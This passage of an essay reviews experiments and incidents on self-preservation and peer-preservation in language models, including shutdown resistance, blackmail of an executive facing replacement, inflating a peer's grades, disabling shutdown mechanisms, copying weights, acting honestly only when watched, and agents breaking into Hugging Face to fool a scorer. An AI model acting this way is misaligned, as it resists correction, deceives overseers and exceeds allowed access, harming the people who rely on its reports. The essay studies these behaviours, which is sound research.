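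Both sides want to prevent AI systems from reproducing without supervision. Any imperfect barrier to reproduction favours whatever gets past it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but doubts that an escape would end in catastrophe. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither has won.

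Ray's work gives a reason to be cautious about that comparison. He noted that computer viruses copy themselves but don't evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. For Tierra, he designed a language in which random changes were less likely to break a program, and he ran the programs inside a simulated computer so that nothing that evolved there could spread to real ones. Boudry says that some viruses do alter their own code, but only because someone built them to. An AI agent that understood its own code could invent changes that work. Boudry and Friederich would not call that blind selection, since the agent would be directing its own evolution. The result would then depend on what the agent was trying to achieve.

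In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) continued the exchange with *Reply to Boudry*, which cites studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability could make an ecosystem possible. They also warn that testers can observe only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare failures.

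Boudry responds that breeders selected animals by their outward behaviour for thousands of years. Those animals, however, could not recognise a test and behave differently during it. He also argues that a deceptive language model has no stake in its deception, because once it is in use, deceiving people does not affect its future copying. This argument is strong for a single conversation but weaker before release, when a developer may keep a model that passes a safety test and discard one that fails.

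### What would make AI evolve self-preservation

The outcome depends first on who controls copying. If agents can obtain computing power and run copies of themselves on it, those that avoid deletion will leave more copies, whatever their makers intended. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for the ability to replicate, traits that persist from one version to the next, sources of variation, selection pressures, and access to tools such as web browsers and cloud computers. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

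As long as people do the copying, much depends on what they select for. Self-preserving behaviour will spread only if it improves an agent's results or accompanies something that does. A company that wanted an agent to run a service for months might favour versions that recover well from interruptions, and some of those versions might treat a deliberate shutdown as another interruption. If the company also discarded versions that failed tests of stopping on command, selection would favour obedience.

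Selection also requires variants to inherit their traits. A model that escaped and made perfect copies of itself could spread widely without evolving. Boudry and Friederich add that developers often redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. But a modified copy of a model usually keeps most of its parameters, and an agent can pass on its instructions, memories and tools. Unlike an animal, it can also pass on improvements acquired during use. Rana and Singh want developers to record what each system inherits, so that inspectors can tell whether a system has become a lineage.

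Boudry thinks that a desire for self-preservation must be either programmed in or the product of thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out instrumental reasons for staying in operation, which can arise without selection. Simple forms of exploitation can also evolve quickly. In Tierra, it took roughly 300,000 instructions for every program in a full memory to copy itself once, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, so about ten rounds of copying could be enough for them to evolve. A unified drive to stay alive might take far longer to evolve, or might never evolve.

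An AI system that escaped and began to reproduce on its own would start with whatever dispositions its training had given it. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, similarly, differ from wolves because people bred their ancestors. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

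## Experiments on self-preservation and peer-preservation in language models

Researchers test for self-preservation and peer-preservation by giving a language model a chance to prevent its own shutdown or another model's, and recording what it does. Asking the model whether it wants to survive is a poor substitute, because developers train models to give acceptable answers to such questions. Many models interfere with the shutdown in these tests, but interference alone doesn't show self-concern.

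Experimenters can help separate self-concern from other explanations for why a model resists shutdown by changing the situation. If the model resists only to complete a task, it should stop once shutdown no longer threatens the task. If it has misread its orders, it should comply once they are clear. If it is playing a character, such as a science fiction computer facing shutdown, it should respond to cues in the story even when it has nothing at stake. Resistance that comes from self-concern should persist when the task is safe, the orders are clear and the story cues are gone.

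### Orders to shut down

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

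The researchers had told the models to solve the problems but had not told them to allow the shutdown, so the models may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers told the models to allow it, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work lowered its resistance to 67 percent. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the researchers said that this instruction took priority over all others.

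Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the orders were still unclear. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they explained to three of the models exactly how to comply, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told each model that it was being shut down so that it could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with self-concern should have resisted more after learning this.

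Two of Schlatter and colleagues' findings don't fit this explanation so well. Models resisted more when the warning added that they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers train models to treat as most authoritative. If models resisted only because they were ranking conflicting orders, they should have been more likely to obey it there. Unclear orders probably explain most of the resistance in this test, but they don't explain why the threat of permanent shutdown increased it.

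### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to the email of a fictional company. A model could work out from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

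In the main version, the company was also about to abandon the goal it had given the model, so blackmail could have been a means to that goal. Lynch and colleagues also tried versions in which the replacement would pursue the same goal, and many models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a blackmail rate of 84 percent in a similar test where the replacement shared the model's values. These results are harder to explain as attempts to complete a task, since a coffee robot has no reason to resist being switched off if a second robot is ready to take over. However, the models may have treated the assurance about their replacement as unreliable.

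The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and only one way out. To see whether this mattered, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had been playing a part in a story, we might expect more blackmail when it thought the situation was fictional. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model already inclined to behave well may be more likely to suspect a test.

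In March 2026, Google DeepMind concluded that earlier cases of blackmail and similar scheming came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without this emphasis, scheming to avoid shutdown dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never include such language in their prompts. This supports the view that the models were mostly protecting a task, and it means that we can infer little from a rate of 96 percent about how often a model would attempt blackmail in an office.

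### The same upgrade from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tests models with requests for business advice rather than dramatic scenarios. A company uses one AI system and is considering replacing it with a better one. Each model advises the company twice on the basis of the same test scores, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A model that based its advice only on the scores would give the same advice both times, however large an improvement it required before recommending a change.

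The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which the new system was better on average by up to 5 percentage points. Their self-preservation rate, or SPR, is the share of scenarios in which the model favours whichever system it is supposed to be:

SPR = (1/N) × Σ 1[φᵢ(incumbent) = keep and φᵢ(replacement) = switch]

N is the number of scenarios, and φᵢ is the model's advice in scenario i. The bracket equals 1 if the model's advice is "keep" as the incumbent and "switch" as the replacement, and 0 otherwise. A model that gives this pair of answers in 350 of the 1,000 scenarios has an SPR of 35 percent.

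Of the 23 models, 13 had an SPR above 40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 percent, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 13.8 percent. Three models had rates above 75 percent: Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, Mistral Nemo and the standard version of Qwen3-30B. The rate did not track general ability. GPT-5.2 did best on a hard science test but had a rate of 61.3 percent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had a rate of 20.3 percent.

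A model that answered by coin toss would have an SPR of 25 percent, so a score near that level means little by itself. But such a model would also vote against its own role in another 25 percent of scenarios. Migliarini and colleagues published the full breakdown for a few models, and most of those almost never vote against their own role.

| Model | Keep in both roles | Switch in both roles | Favours its own role | Votes against its own role |
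|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

When the columns are added up, gpt-oss-20b recommended the upgrade in about 42 percent of scenarios as the incumbent and 96 percent as the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it more often as the incumbent (90 percent) than as the replacement (70 percent), so its very low SPR does not show that it is perfectly impartial. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training has made it too ready to yield to the other model.

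The biased models justified their recommendations with claims about the drawbacks of switching, which nobody had mentioned. A model would warn of integration problems or praise its own proven reliability when it was the incumbent, but call the same drawbacks negligible when it was the replacement. Models did this most when the two systems were less than 2 points apart, when either recommendation is easy to defend.

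Caution about upgrades could explain some of the incumbents' advice. To check, the researchers asked the models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders, without assigning them a role. The standard version of Qwen3-30B agreed with its outside verdict in about 87 percent of scenarios as the replacement but only 32 percent as the incumbent, so the distortion came mainly from the incumbent role.

Longer reasoning reduced the SPR. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8 percent with a small reasoning allowance to 37.9 percent with a large one. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 41.6 to 85.6 percent. Models that reason at length may notice that their role shouldn't affect the advice, or that someone is testing them. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent. However, if the models had been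 hiding a stronger bias, suppressing the internal signal associated with suspecting a test should have raised the rate, and it did not in either of the two models the researchers tried.

Self-concern is an unlikely explanation because nothing in this test threatens the model itself. The incumbent exists only in the prompt, with invented scores, and the same model argues for the incumbent's removal a moment later. The model may be defending its assigned side, as a debating student would, since a question such as "should we keep using you?" could seem to invite a defence. Telling the standard Qwen3-30B to put the company's interests before its own cut its rate from 76.6 to 48.3 percent, and telling it to accept replacement cut the rate to 32.1 percent. Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining rate as evidence of a robust objective that competes with instructions. It might equally reflect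 a strong habit of speaking for the assigned role, but either would lead the model to give a company bad advice.

### Hunger and poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents move around a grid in search of food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died when it ran out. Agents could also reproduce, give energy away, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

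In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell to 16.7 percent. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If so, a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o's two attack rates would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, even if the prompt had no effect.

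In another test, the agents had orders to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when the route led through lethal poison. Masumori and Ikegami describe this as putting self-preservation before the task. But the agents that obeyed made only about half as much progress through the poison as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. So an agent that wanted only the treasure might also have avoided the poison.

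The models did not behave as if one survival instinct governed both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour for energy in half of the trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy it needed to live but obeyed the order to cross the poison in only a third of trials. The agents look more like the animals that Kirkpatrick and Navarrete described, which have many specific responses to danger, although the agents may be responding to familiar kinds of story instead.

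### Protecting another model

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz looked for something more like concern for others. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they gave models ordinary office tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing files from a server. While working, the model came across information showing that doing the task properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or to the deletion of its weights, the stored parameters it needs to run. It also came across a record of how well the two agents had worked together. The researchers did not tell the model to protect the other agent.

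All eight models exhibited peer-preservation. In some trials they inflated the other agent's grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved the weights to safety, and some behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching. Because a model may grade generously even when no shutdown is at stake, the researchers subtracted how often it inflated grades in those cases. A model that inflated 45 out of 100 grades with a shutdown at stake and 10 out of 100 without one would have a rate of 35 percent.

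According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Models sometimes protected uncooperative peers too, but less often. AI Papers: Deep Dive's *When AI Models Quietly Protect Each Other From Shutdown* (2026), a podcast episode with an AI-written script, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an uncooperative peer about 15 percent of the time.

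This behaviour is hard to explain as a means of completing the assigned task, since it spoiled the task. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, so DeepMind's explanation of the blackmail results doesn't apply here. Confusion about the instructions is also unlikely for at least one model, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. When other researchers repeated part of the study, Kimi nearly always recognised in its written reasoning that saving the weights went against its instructions, and gave a reason for doing it anyway.

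Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1 percent of trials when alone and in 31 percent when it knew of a peer. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. In Potter and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". Taken at face value, this reasoning makes the model's survival a means to the peer's benefit, which isn't self-concern. Alternatively, the mention of a partner may have turned a dull office task into a story about loyalty, and the model may have continued it.

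According to the podcast AI Papers: A Deep Dive, Gemini 3 Pro saved its own weights in about 92 percent of trials when the threat was deletion and no peer was present. The rate of 1 percent is therefore weak evidence that it cares little about its own survival. Disabling a shutdown mechanism is plainly an offence, while moving a valuable file off a doomed server can look like ordinary prudence. The podcast also points out that the experiment lacked a comparison with a file that nobody could regard as a colleague, such as an old manual. If models went to similar lengths to save a manual, part of what the researchers measured would be a reluctance to delete things.

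Critics also object that the situations were artificial. Doing the job properly always led to a shutdown, and few companies keep records of how much their AI agents trust one another. The researchers partly answered this by repeating the weight-saving test in software that companies use to run real agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently saved its peer's weights.

The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. The researchers who repeated the study tested five of the same models and again found that models protected cooperative peers more, but their figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model, perhaps because Google had changed it in the meantime.

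### Whether lineage matters

Peer-preservation would resemble kin concern only if models protected their relatives more than strangers. Relatedness has no settled meaning for language models, but we could define it as biologists do, by how far two individuals share the same differences from the population average. Two copies of one model would have a relatedness of 1. A fine-tuned version would be close to 1, since it keeps most of the original's parameters, and a rival company's model would be near 0. Under Hamilton's rule, a model facing replacement should step aside for a fine-tuned version of itself whenever the benefit clearly exceeds the cost, but never for an unrelated model.

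Migliarini and colleagues' results go in this direction, but not nearly as far. When they told the standard Qwen3-30B that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, its self-preservation rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent. When they mentioned a competitor instead, it rose to 81.4 percent. The rates for the competitor and the near-copy therefore differed by less than 14 points. The reasoning version's rate fell further, from 33.2 to 16.7 percent, but it varied by about 15 points from one run to the next.

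They then used real products and their published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Sonnet had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 also preferred its successor, GPT-5.2, to outside models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such preference and accepted nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

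A preference for successors can be sensible advice, because a company that already uses one firm's model may find that firm's next model easier to install. Newer models also tend to have better scores, so the comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is uneven. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell whether the preference comes from what the models know about product families or from deliberate training. Adding one sentence about fine-tuning gives better evidence because it left the scores unchanged, but its effect was small.

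The peer-preservation studies give even less support to the idea that lineage matters. Models also protected peers with invented names that belong to no real model family, according to AI Papers: A Deep Dive. In a replication, researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence against the idea that models favour their own kind. It suggests that a history of working together, along with the prospect of harm to a colleague, is enough to make models protect that colleague.

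Protecting a peer because of past cooperation is closer to Trivers's reciprocal altruism than to kin altruism, though a model clearing out a server has no reason to expect a favour in return. A trust score in a company file may instead act as a cue of kinship, as years of living in the same home do for a younger brother. A proper test of whether lineage matters would give a model several peers with the same record of cooperation, including a copy of itself and a model made by a rival company, and compare how hard it tried to save each. Even a clear preference for copies would not show that selection had produced it, because a model could learn from human writing that people favour their own family or group.

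### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Laboratory scenarios can't show what motivates agents in situations nobody scripted. The best evidence on that comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

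Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found other ways to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, lists other reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared computing resources. METR adds that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", but none of these reasons is a wish to stay alive.

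Some agents risked their own runs by trying experiments that could crash their systems or end their chances of passing, so that the others would learn about the scorer. Recruiters among the agents looked for volunteers with little working budget left, and told at least one that its score was already worthless while its sacrifice could save hundreds of others. An agent in that position had so little to lose that even slight concern for others would be enough to favour helping, so these sacrifices are weaker evidence of devotion than they first appear.

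The agent that started the message board treated itself as replaceable. When a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent sent over its notes and reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. Yudkowsky's 2001 account of self-preservation as a means to an agent's goals predicts this, since the newcomer had the same goal.

Nearly all the agents were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. The agents were mostly copies helping copies, like the clones in Waibel and colleagues' robot groups. But they also faced the same problem and were working against the same scorer, which would give even unrelated agents a reason to cooperate. The incident offers no comparison with unrelated agents, so it can't show that being copies made a difference.

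METR's findings also bear on LeCun's remark that the agents had done exactly what people asked. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, yet more than 90 percent of those already established on the message board joined it. They were pursuing a passing score, which was close to what their makers had asked for but not the same. In a June progress report, published before the incident, METR (2026) had described agents that routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

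The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records to read that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not test whether its agents would have stopped if ordered to.

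## Training studies on the source of self-preserving behaviour

To find out which part of training makes a model resist shutdown, researchers have to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes. Tests on finished models can show when they resist, but can't separate the effects of different training stages. Masumori and Ikegami, for example, attribute the survival behaviour in their simulation to pretraining, but the models they tested had also gone through later stages of training, any of which could have produced it.

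### Three hypotheses

The imitation hypothesis is that models resist shutdown because they learned from text full of people who want to live and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. If so, adding or removing such text should change how often a model resists, even if the rest of its training stays the same.

The task-reward hypothesis is that self-preserving behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests with maths problems. A model rewarded only for correct answers in maths and coding may learn to get around obstacles, including a shutdown. If so, resistance should increase with the amount of such training, and it could appear in agents that were never trained on text.

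The reasoning hypothesis is that a model with a goal works out on the spot, as the coffee robot does, that shutdown would prevent it from achieving that goal. Resistance to shutdown should then depend mostly on the goal and the situation. Changing the training text should matter only if it changes what the model values, what it believes or how well it reasons.

All three could be true at once. A model might acquire a character in pretraining, become persistent through reinforcement learning, and use reasoning to decide what to do about a shutdown.

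### An early result with two readings

Since 2022, there has been evidence that training affects what models say about being shut down. Perez et al. (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Larger models expressed a stronger desire to preserve their goals. Models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

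Hubinger, who worked on the study, took this as concrete evidence that models were pursuing instrumental goals. A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that any large language model can play an "AI" character that resists being shut down, as well as many characters that don't. The study's results don't show which reading is right, because it recorded what models said about shutdown, not what they did to avoid it. The study also doesn't test the task-reward hypothesis, since the reward was based on people's opinions of the answers, not on finishing tasks.

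### Changing what models read about AI

The most direct way to test imitation is to train models from scratch on different text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

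The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The bad answers were actions, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with many different goals. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions.

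| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad answers, situations covered by the documents | Bad answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the rate of bad answers by only 6 points, from 45 to 51 percent, in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. A model that answered at random would give the bad answer half the time, so neither rate shows much of a tendency toward or away from bad answers.

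Filtering provides better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models worse, since it lowered the rate of bad behaviour by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filtered text still included most of what people have written about their own fear of death, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining bad behaviour, if any, comes from human self-concern.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs gave bad answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which would be unexpected if models simply imitated what they read. Tice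 and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

The questions also covered deception and flattery, so these rates don't measure self-preservation alone. The models chose between written options and took no actions. The later training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions, so the study can't compare imitation with task reward.

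### Why Claude blackmailed

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such misbehaviour. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

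Kutasov and colleagues now think a gap in the safety training was largely responsible for the model's behaviour in the blackmail test. Nearly all of the training had consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the test the model worked on its own with access to email. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

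In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training had become tied to the Claude character. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

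These results support the imitation hypothesis, but a remedy doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a problem. Aspirin relieves headaches, though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, stories about admirable AIs might teach a model better values regardless of what led it to blackmail people.

The case against the other two causes is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, and that this training improved even a model without the special documents. But they used training environments designed to make the model harmless. They did not test reinforcement learning that rewards finishing difficult tasks, which could have the opposite effect.

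The researchers also compared ways of ending the behaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. This only reduced its average misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent.

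Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. Because these examples were so different from the tests, the improvement is more likely to extend to other situations.

The models' written explanations give some support to the reasoning hypothesis. A typical blackmailer had been told to serve American interests, and it reasoned that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so" and that it therefore had to act. After the training on advice, a model in the same position still considered blackmail and still saw that shutdown would frustrate its goal, but it decided that the goal did not justify blackmail. It seems to have given more weight to other things, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent with several goals may not pursue everything that would help with one of them.

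The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Similar training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

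A later study published by Anthropic found other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code. Chin argues that a model trained to stop blackmailing will express the same motive in another way. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since an agent that hides a change to code is not necessarily protecting itself or its goal.

### Copying a motive and having one

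If the imitation hypothesis is right, natural selection can influence a model indirectly, through what people have written about their fear of death. To predict the text of a story about a hostage, a model has to capture what a frightened person would say and what that person would do to escape. A model that has learned this can produce the same behaviour when someone casts it as the character in danger. This can happen even if nobody designed a survival instinct and earlier models were never selected for one.

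A model that pleads for its life may be playing a character, as an actor does on stage. Its training text also includes stories of martyrs, people who are tired of living, and robots that switch themselves off to save their crew, and it learns to continue those too. We would expect self-concern to persist when the character or setting changed, but so far the behaviour has often changed with them. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour much less often when the prompt described the situation as a game, and many models argued for keeping or replacing the same system depending on which side they were on.

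*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an attempt to directly teach a model to express self-concern. The training examples were single answers that presented the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to the question "Are you alive?" said that the model was not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

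The researchers then tested the model in 36 longer scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or loss of access, and another model scored its self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own preservation, as it had learned to do, but did nothing else to secure it, such as refusing to cooperate or deceiving anyone. This is only one conversation, and a model with a real but weak wish to survive might have done the same.

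A model that only copies a motive can be nearly as dangerous to the people around it as one that has the motive. An executive blackmailed by a model is no better off if the model was playing a part. The difference could also become hard to detect. If later training fixed one character so firmly that it guided the model's plans in every setting, and that character wanted to live, we would have much less reason to say the model was only acting.

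### Reward without human text

Agents trained without any text can show whether reward is enough to produce self-preserving behaviour. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to collect coins on grids of up to five squares by five. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown by one step. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the button, but needs the extra step to reach a coin worth 4.

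An agent rewarded for the value of its coins does best in this grid by delaying its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained this way usually settled on one run length in each grid. So reinforcement learning can teach an agent to prolong its operation without any human text to imitate. However, the agent learns this only because a longer run earns more, and a network this simple may treat the button that delays shutdown as just another square on the way to a coin.

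*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the paper by Krakovna and Kramar that Thorstad criticised, extends the argument to situations an agent has not met in training. If the agent could settle in any of n states other than shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent. But this predicts the agent's behaviour only if all those goals are equally likely, which Thorstad denies.

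The evidence that rewarding language models for finishing tasks leads to self-preserving behaviour is indirect. Chin notes that shutdown resistance varies greatly between companies' models, and infers that particular training choices cause it, rather than something inherent to language models. That seems right, but companies differ in their pretraining text and safety training as well as in their use of reinforcement learning. A better test would be to reward copies of one pretrained model to different degrees for finishing tasks, then measure how often each resists shutdown. No study has yet done this, or combined it with changes to the pretraining text.

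Later training can also produce resistance in a way that doesn't neatly fit any of the three hypotheses. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The changes covered eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read some of the examples predicted the side effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

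Ye and colleagues were looking for these effects, so their total doesn't measure how often such effects occur by accident. But it does mean developers can't rule out their fine-tuning data as a source of resistance just because nothing in it seems to be about shutdown.

The reasoning hypothesis is hard to test by changing the training, because anything that makes a model worse at reasoning will also make it worse at many other tasks. The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from changing the prompt. Scheming to avoid shutdown became rare when Google DeepMind stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. But a model that was continuing a story would also respond to such a change. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why models resorted to blackmail when their replacement shared their goal.

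So far, the training experiments support imitation more strongly than any other explanation of self-preserving behaviour, at least imitation of fiction and other writing about AI. They don't show how much general human writing contributes, or whether rewarding language models for finishing tasks makes them resist shutdown more.

### Training agents not to care how long they last

Developers may be able to reduce self-preserving behaviour without knowing where it came from. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer a one-hour run that produces five paperclips to a one-hour run that produces four, but it would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however many paperclips either produced. Thornley defines an agent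 as preferring an option if it reliably chooses it, and as having no preference if it chooses at random.

This drops the assumption in Thornley's theorem that an agent can rank any two prospects. Thornley illustrates the alternative with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

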